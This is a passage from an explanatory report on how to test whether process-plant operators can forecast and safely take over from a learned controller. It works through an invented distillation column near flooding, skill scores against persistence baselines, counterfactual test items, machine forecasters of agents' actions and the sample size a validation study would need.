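These results support giving operators practice in control, but they don't show that forecasting is useless as training. The people who made predictions in Osman and Speekenbrink's study did well because they forecast the system they would later have to run. In a forecasting task about a learned controller, operators usually predict the controller's next action instead. An operator can predict every change in steam without learning what the steam does to the column, so questions about the resulting plant state may be better preparation. The laboratory systems were also far simpler than a plant, and in the sugar factory and chatbot tasks nothing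 happened until the person made a choice.

### Taking over the column at 95%

When a controller hands back a plant, the operator needs several abilities that questions about its next action don't test:

- forecasting what the plant will do without the controller
- allowing for delays and unfamiliar gains at the new operating point (a gain is how much a measurement changes when somebody changes a setting by a given amount)
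- judging how close the limits are
- making the changes by hand, which takes practice

Suppose the invented column is in a high-throughput run at 94% of the flooding rate. From 14:40 the feed gets steadily warmer and brings in more vapour. The controller compensates by cutting steam 1% every five minutes, and the column stays close to 95%. At 15:10 the instrument that measures purity fails. The controller can no longer confirm that any action is permitted, so it hands the column back to the operator.

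The operator on duty has forecast every one of these cuts correctly, but has not seen how the column behaves when the cuts stop and the feed is still getting warmer. Each cut removed about as much vapour as the feed added in five minutes, roughly one percentage point of the flooding rate. Without the cuts, the column gains 0.2 points a minute and floods in 25 minutes.

A good forecaster could keep cutting steam as the controller would have, which would hold off flooding for a while. But less steam also leaves more of the lighter product in the bottom of the column, and the controller used the purity measurement to determine when to stop cutting. It handed back control because it had lost that measurement, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what to do now.

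The operator also has to cope with delay, because the instrument is broken and each laboratory result takes 20 minutes. An operator who adjusts the steam every five minutes, as the controller did, will have made four adjustments before learning the effect of the first. If the first was the right size and the other three matched it, the total change is four times what was needed.

Gains cause trouble when operators rely on habits from the old operating point. Suppose staff used to correct poor purity by raising steam and reflux by 3%, repeating this if needed. At 80% of the flooding rate, two such increases bring the column to about 85%, which is harmless. From 95%, the first brings it to nearly 98% and the second floods it. The effect on purity can also reverse, because vapour that moves fast enough carries liquid droplets up the column and worsens the separation. An operator who responds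 to falling purity by raising steam again will then reduce it further.

The operator also has to judge how much time is left, since a response time means little without it. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had drivers supervise automated steering round a bend in a simulator. At some point the steering began to drift, and the severity of the drift determined how soon the car would leave the road. The researchers scored each takeover by the time remaining:

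time left at takeover = time available when the failure began − reaction time.

If a car would leave the road in 4.7 seconds, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond has 3.2 seconds left, but only half a second if the car would leave in two. When failures were milder, drivers responded more slowly and the time they had left varied more. Mole and colleagues' model of these responses predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

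The time available on the column is uncertain. Operators usually infer the distance to flooding from other measurements, such as the pressure difference, and the true limit shifts with the feed and with dirt on the trays. If the column floods when the display reads 97%, the operator has 10 minutes instead of 25.

Finally, the operator has to carry out the changes, using skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. Driving may offer an example, since *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that when a car steers itself, the driver's eyes no longer guide the hands. It cites an experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle swerved further and came closer to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along.

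Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, tried to predict how well people control a car in the first seconds after a takeover. Their model includes errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and moving. It estimates these from the driver's steering and pedal use and keeps updating them, because a driver's state changes quickly during a takeover. In a study with 41 people, it identified hazardous takeovers earlier than versions that did not adapt. A test taken beforehand would miss these changes in the driver's state, just as it would miss the workload and fatigue of the students in the air traffic simulation.

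An operator who takes over a column has to choose the size of each change and wait long enough before making the next. The column changes over minutes, so this doesn't take a driver's reflexes. In the invented example, nobody on the shift has practised doing so near flooding, and the sugar factory experiments suggest that a lecture would not make up for that.

### Noticing trouble sooner

Forecasting can still help with a takeover by showing the operator that something is wrong. On an ordinary high-throughput run, the column's controller raises steam until 14:40 and then holds it. An operator who expects this will notice the first cut in steam at 14:45, 25 minutes before the hand-back at 15:10. A colleague who watches only the distance to flooding will see a nearly constant figure until then.

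Those 25 minutes double the time before the column floods. They are also easier to use, because the purity instrument still works and the controller is still running. The operator can investigate why the steam is falling, find the warm feed and reduce the throughput gradually. Even knowing only the controller's routine behaviour helps here, because the operator can then notice the departure from it.

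A surprise is stronger evidence that the controller is about to hand back control when the operator is rarely surprised in ordinary hours. Suppose the controller hands back control in one hour out of 100, and an unexpected move precedes 80% of the hand-backs. A weak forecaster is also surprised in 20% of ordinary hours, and a strong one in 2%. When the weak forecaster is surprised, the chance that a hand-back is coming is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. For the strong forecaster, it is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0198), or about 29%. The strong forecaster therefore has much better reason to investigate a surprise, although most surprises will still be harmless.

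People don't always act on a surprise they notice. In Engström and colleagues' account, they can resolve a mismatch by changing the situation or by changing their expectation. The operator who sees the unexpected cut might decide that the controller has found a new way to save steam. Learned controllers make this conclusion more tempting because they do sometimes find better settings than people would. The high-trust drivers on the test track showed surprise as early as the others but steered later.

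An early warning is also more useful to an operator who knows the plant. An operator who understands how warmer feed affects the column can use the 25 minutes to bring it back towards 80%, while one who only knows how the controller behaves may do best to call for help.

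## How can a test separate understanding from familiarity with routine behaviour?

An operator can get a high forecast score on a steady plant without understanding its controller. If the controller of the hypothetical distillation column usually repeats its last move, an operator who always answers "the same as last time" will usually be right. Test designers need to know what score that answer would get, and include enough questions where it is wrong.

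### The score for "the same as last time"

The persistence baseline is the accuracy of a forecaster who always predicts that the controller will repeat its last move. Weather forecasters use the same kind of baseline when they compare a forecast with the prediction that tomorrow will be like today.

A rule that assumes current behaviour will continue can score well on a test. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined a common test for software that plans a car's path, which measures how far the software's proposed path for the next three seconds lies from the path the human driver took. In 73.9% of the recorded data, the car was driving straight ahead. A rule that kept going straight at the current speed was off by 0.83 metres on average, while one elaborate planner, in a version that did not receive the car's speed,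 was off by 1.03 metres. But the rule's paths hit the edge of the road 8.62% of the time, compared with 1.93% for the planner.

Versions of the planner that did receive the speed beat the persistence rule on distance too. Li and colleagues also replaced a second planner's camera images with blanks, and its paths became only slightly worse as long as it knew the car's speed and direction. An operator who forecasts each move from the previous one could likewise do well without looking at the plant.

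A skill score measures how far a person improves on the baseline:

skill score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This score uses the earlier correction for chance, but with persistence as the baseline instead of guessing. An operator who matches persistence scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. If persistence is right 86% of the time, an operator who is right 89% of the time has a skill score of 0.03 / 0.14, or about 0.21.

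The designer should use the most accurate simple rule as the baseline. On a column that follows a daily pattern, "the same as this time yesterday" may be a more accurate prediction than "the same as five minutes ago".

### Two operators, 100 questions

Suppose two operators of the invented column each answer 90 routine items, about situations the controller often handles, and 10 off-routine items, about situations it rarely or never handles. All the figures are made up.

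| | Routine items right (of 90) | Off-routine items right (of 10) | Raw accuracy | Skill score | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same as last time" | 85 | 1 | 86% | 0 | 52% |
| Operator A | 88 | 1 | 89% | 0.21 | 54% |
| Operator B | 80 | 7 | 87% | 0.07 | 79% |

Raw accuracy and the skill score both rank A first. The skill score shows that A's 89% is only a little better than persistence, but it can't change the ranking because it subtracts the same baseline from everyone's accuracy and divides by the same number. B ranks first only when the designer calculates accuracy separately for each kind of item and averages the two. This gives A (97.8% + 10%) / 2, or about 54%, and B (88.9% + 70%) / 2, or about 79%.

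In this average, each off-routine item counts nine times as much as a routine one. A plant should be open that this weighting is a judgement about what matters. It should also report the two accuracies alongside the average, because B did worse than persistence on the routine items. B sometimes expected a change that didn't come, and an operator who does this often may interrupt a controller that is working properly.

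Averaging two separate skill scores would be a mistake here. Persistence misses only 5 routine items, so those few items determine the whole routine score (0.6 for A and −1 for B), and the average would put A ahead again.

Ten off-routine items are too few to measure either operator well. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on such items is about 35% to 93% for B and almost zero to about 45% for A. B is probably better than A, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. Scores of 7 and 5 would give the plant almost no evidence of a difference. With 40 off-routine items, the uncertainty in B's score would fall from about 28 percentage points either way to about 14.

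The items also have to come from different events, because ten questions about one afternoon with water in the feed mostly test whether the operator understood that afternoon. The average doesn't depend on how many items of each kind the test includes, so the designer can ask 40 of each.

Off-routine items may need to be scored separately for each condition. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. An operator who has watched the controller cope with cold feed may therefore assume it can cope with wet feed too. A single off-routine score would hide that mistake if most of the items involved cold feed.

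### Holding back whole operating regions

Test questions drawn at random from plant records may not be new to the operator, because the column at 14:05 looks much as it did at 14:00. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict the output of a classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories). Unlike three earlier studies, theirs used separate examples for learning and testing.

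In a plant, the training and test cases need to be further apart than that. The trainer could teach with records from days when the column stayed below 90% of the flooding rate, then test with records from above it. Operators who had worked out that the controller trades throughput against the risk of flooding could still reason to an answer, while those who had memorised patterns would have nothing to match. Some fault-finding experiments on simulated chemical plants used a similar scale of difficulty, testing trainees on faults they had practised, then on new faults, then on a second plant.

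The designer can't choose what experienced operators have already seen, but shift records show which conditions each has worked in. A test item may then be routine for one operator and off-routine for another. Some conditions may also be new to the controller because its training never covered them. Its exact moves there may be erratic, so it is fairer to ask operators whether it will hand back control.

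How operators reach an answer also matters. In *Training Process Control Skills*, Shepherd (1992) argued that plant operators' skill in diagnosing faults transfers to non-routine situations if they analyse a problem by rules, but not if they only recognise patterns. Correct answers alone don't show which method a trainee is using, so he recommended "withheld information" training, in which trainees see no readings until they ask for them and the instructor notes what they ask for.

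A forecasting test could borrow this method. An operator who asks only for the controller's last move is assuming that the controller will keep doing the same thing, even if the forecast is right. One who asks for the feed temperature and the pressure difference is at least considering what might make the controller act differently. Shepherd was writing about diagnosis, so a plant would have to check that the method works for forecasts.

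### Questions about altered situations

The "what would it do if" questions described earlier, also called counterfactual questions, are harder to answer from memory. But they need balancing, because if most alterations leave the controller's move unchanged, always answering "no change" becomes another easy way to score well. Hase and Bansal had people forecast the classifier's answers to altered versions of movie reviews and personal records, and chose the alterations so that its answer changed half of the time. Anyone who always answered "no change" would get 50%.

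An altered situation should also be physically possible. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that many of their altered reviews contained wording that no real review would use. On the column, colder feed changes the temperatures and pressures further up. If the designer changes only the feed reading, the policy will still produce a move, but for a state the column can never be in. The designer can avoid this by running the altered feed through a simulator first and then giving the policy all the resulting readings.

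An explanation of a controller's policy can't replace running the controller to find the correct answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had five language models forecast how another model would respond to altered inputs, with and without that model's explanation of its behaviour. Explanations from specially trained models helped the weaker forecasters but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations confidently named specific changes that would alter the response and were often wrong. The forecasters were machines, but a plant display that confidently gives the wrong reason for a move could mislead a good operator in the same way.

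### "What it will do" and "what I would do"

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted an AI model's choices in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what the AI chose. Operators' predictions of a controller may also be closer to what a person would do than to what the controller does.

Operators can score well by forecasting what they would do themselves if the controller mostly behaves like the staff. If an operator would have made the same move as the controller on 75 of 100 items, this strategy scores 75% without any knowledge of the controller. The designer can detect it by asking both "What would you do?" and "What will the controller do?", then looking at the 25 items on which the operator's own choice differs from the controller's move. An operator who forecasts their own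 choice on those items will get all 25 wrong. It is better to ask the two questions in separate sessions, because people who have just stated their own choice may stick to it.

Hase and Bansal handled a similar problem by choosing items so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on the other half. People who just worked out the true answer would then predict the classifier's answer correctly only half the time. For the column, the designer could take half the items from moments when the controller acted differently from how the staff would have.

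### Admitting that you can't tell

Operators who know the limits of their understanding can watch the plant more closely or call a colleague. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies explanations by language models, lets people report such limits by answering that they cannot infer what the model would do.

If the score leaves out "can't tell" answers, operators can keep their accuracy high by answering only the easy items. Hase and Bansal made people forecast every item so that explanations covering only a few cases would not look better than they were.

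A test can ask for a forecast on every item and have operators mark the ones they are unsure of. Suppose Operator B marked four of the ten off-routine items, and all three of B's mistakes were among them. B was then right on all six unmarked items. Another operator who scored 7 out of 10 and marked nothing would have been wrong three times without knowing it. Asking for a probability with each forecast, and scoring it with the Brier score, gives the same information in finer steps.

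### When the test teaches the answers

A question can reveal what it is testing. Operators who are asked "What would the controller do if there were water in the feed?" learn that water matters, and they may remember it at the next hand-back. Two statements in the Iowa test of cruise control came close to describing failures that the drivers later met. Designers can reduce the problem by mixing in questions about conditions that don't affect the controller and by withholding the correct answers until the takeovers are over.

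Repeating a test also makes it harder to tell why people improved. Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for a set of new items, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new items a second time. The researchers credited any improvement to the explanations, but a second look at the examples could have helped by itself. A group that repeated the whole procedure without explanations would have separated the two effects.

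Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, using more than 2,100 forecasts from 32 students, and found little improvement in the forecasts. Only 2 of their 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Most conditions had about 200 forecasts, but the estimates of improvement were still uncertain by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points either way. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether their forecasts were right.

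### Machine forecasts as a reference

A low score may mean that the operator understands little, or that nobody could have predicted the controller's moves from the information given. Researchers can estimate how predictable a controller is by training software to predict its moves.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger did this in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (NeurIPS 2024) with four agents that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Two, MuZero and Thinker, planned explicitly by trying out moves in an internal model of the game before acting. A third, DRC, had no separate planning step but behaved as if it planned, for instance by playing better when it had more time to compute. The fourth, IMPALA, did not plan.

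For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate neural network, the forecaster, on up to 50,000 recorded moves to predict the agent's next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, the forecaster was correct 40% of the time when it received only the current position and move, and 87% when it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. For the other two agents, the forecaster received the activity inside their networks instead, which improved its predictions moderately.

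Chung and colleagues also trained a model of the game, simulated five moves by DRC and IMPALA inside it, and gave the result to the forecaster. When the model was accurate, the forecasts were even better than those made from the plans of MuZero and Thinker.

They then made accurate modelling harder in three ways: by shrinking the model, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, and by displaying the agent's position slightly wrong. Forecasts from simulation generally worsened more than forecasts from plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent placed in a poor model meets situations unlike any in its training and behaves differently from usual. Neither kind of forecast was clearly better at predicting whether the agent would step on a marked square within five moves, which is the question closest to asking whether the column will approach flooding within the hour.

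The same techniques could work for a plant, depending on the controller. A forecaster could read the path that model predictive control calculates. For a controller that doesn't calculate a path, such as the cooling controller, an engineer would have to run a copy of the policy in a plant simulator. Chung and colleagues' results suggest that this would work well where the simulator is accurate, but it may be inaccurate in conditions close to flooding.

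Some agents without an explicit plan may still have one that can be read from their internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses small classifiers to predict DRC's future behaviour from that activity. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the plan can be read directly from particular parts of such a network. Both papers concern the puzzle game Sokoban, and nobody has shown that a plant controller would hold its plans in a form this easy to read.

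A designer can use a machine forecaster to judge how good an operator's score is. Suppose persistence gets 10% of the off-routine items right, a machine that sees the same screens as the operator gets 80%, and Operator B gets 70%. B's gain over persistence is then 60 points, compared with the machine's 70. If the machine had scored only 20%, the designer should suspect that the screens lack the necessary information rather than blame operators who score 15%.

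An operator can score higher than the machine forecaster, because the operator may know things that are missing from the records, such as that a wet batch of feed is on its way. A machine forecaster also needs a lot of data. The column's controller makes 288 moves a day, so it would take almost six months to produce 50,000, and nearly all of them would be routine.

The designer can use that weakness to choose test items. If a forecaster trained only on routine records gets an item right, familiarity could be enough to answer it. Items that this forecaster gets wrong, but the policy's copy in the simulator gets right, are good candidates for testing understanding. This suggestion follows from the Sokoban work, but Chung and colleagues did not try it. They studied one game and four ways of training an agent. Their agents also always took their most probable move, so they were easier to forecast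 than the cooling controller, which occasionally experimented.

### The validation study that is missing

Better questions can make a forecast score harder to earn through habit, but they can't show that the score predicts a safe takeover. None of the studies described so far tested operators' forecasts of a learned controller and then put the same operators through takeovers. On the invented column, such a study could run as follows:

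1. Operators take a forecasting test with at least 40 routine and 40 off-routine items, and do not learn the answers.
2. In a separate session with the controller switched off, they bring the column down from a high rate by hand. This measures manual skill.
3. Over the following weeks, they attend simulator sessions in which the controller sometimes hands back control. They have agreed to this in advance but don't know when it will happen.
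4. Each operator faces six hand-backs with different causes, in varying order. Some follow signs that an attentive operator could notice, and some come without warning.
5. Experts who haven't seen the forecast scores mark each takeover, using measures such as the smallest distance to flooding.

Another group of operators should skip the forecasting test and face the same hand-backs. If they do worse on average than the operators who took the test, those operators learned something from taking it.

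To find out how many people the study needs, the researchers can turn round the formula applied earlier to the Iowa car owners. For a correlation r, a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power,

n = (2.80 / C)² + 3, where C = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

With r = 0.3, C is ½ × ln(1.3 / 0.7), or 0.3095. Dividing 2.80 by 0.3095 gives about 9.05. Squaring that gives about 82, and adding 3 gives an n of about 85. For a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about 194 people. A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable target, slightly above the average correlation between situation awareness and performance that Bakdash and his co-authors found.

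The calculation assumes that the takeover scores are reasonably steady, but in the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, a single takeover was a poor indicator of how a person generally performed. Suppose forecasting skill correlates at 0.42 with an operator's underlying takeover skill. With the same variation in response time as in that experiment, its correlation with an average over six takeovers would be about 0.30, which a study of 85 people could detect. With one takeover each, the correlation would be about 0.16, and the study would need nearly 300 people.

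Manual skill needs its own measure because good operators may be good at everything. Suppose forecasts correlate with takeovers at 0.3, and manual skill correlates with each of them at 0.5. The correlation between forecasts and takeovers among operators of equal manual skill is then

(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.07.

The forecasting test would have added almost nothing to a test of manual skill. Adjusting for manual skill in the analysis is equivalent to losing about one participant. If the operators come from five plants, comparing them only with colleagues at their own plant is equivalent to losing about four more. The study would then need about 90 people, or a little over 100 with 15% added for dropouts.

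The possible results point to different answers to the central question:

| Result | Answer it would support |
|---|---|
| Higher off-routine scores go with safer takeovers, even at equal manual skill | The score predicts a safe takeover |
| Neither routine nor off-routine scores are related to takeovers | The score shows only familiarity with the controller |
| Scores are related to takeovers until manual skill is taken into account | Good operators do well on both, and the plant should test manual skill |
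| Higher routine scores go with later or worse takeovers | Familiarity makes operators less ready to step in |

The second result would need careful interpretation, because even a correlation of exactly zero among 85 operators would be compatible with true correlations from about −0.21 to 0.21. That would rule out a correlation of 0.3 but not one of 0.2. The study would also be too small to establish a modest difference in how routine and off-routine scores correlate with takeovers. Correlations of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, could easily differ by chance.

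Even a clear positive result would have limited use for judging individuals. A correlation of 0.3 might justify using the test to choose what to train operators on, but not to decide who may run the column at night.

### Why a plant would find it hard

Shepherd described the main obstacles more than thirty years ago. Crucial events in a process plant are infrequent, and it is too dangerous to let unskilled people make mistakes with them. Simulators avoid the danger, but they are expensive, so a company rarely buys more than one. Each trainee gets little time on it because engineers and managers also want to use it.

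If each takeover takes an hour, including the quiet period beforehand, 85 operators taking over six times each would need 510 simulator hours, or about 100 at each of five plants. Shepherd's remedy, simple trainers that cover one part of the job, would save some hours. Operators could take the forecasting test on an ordinary computer with still pictures of the control screens, which would leave the full simulator free for takeovers.

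So few learned controllers are running in plants that there probably aren't 85 operators of the same one, and scores on different controllers are hard to compare. A controller that keeps learning, as the cooling controller did, would also change between the forecasting test and the last takeover, so the researchers would have to use a fixed copy of the policy throughout.

Operators also talk to each other, so after the first shift, later crews will know to expect the hand-back. Varying its cause and timing between crews would help. The plant would have to promise that managers won't see individual results, because operators who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to study for the test, and their scores would then measure preparation as well as understanding.
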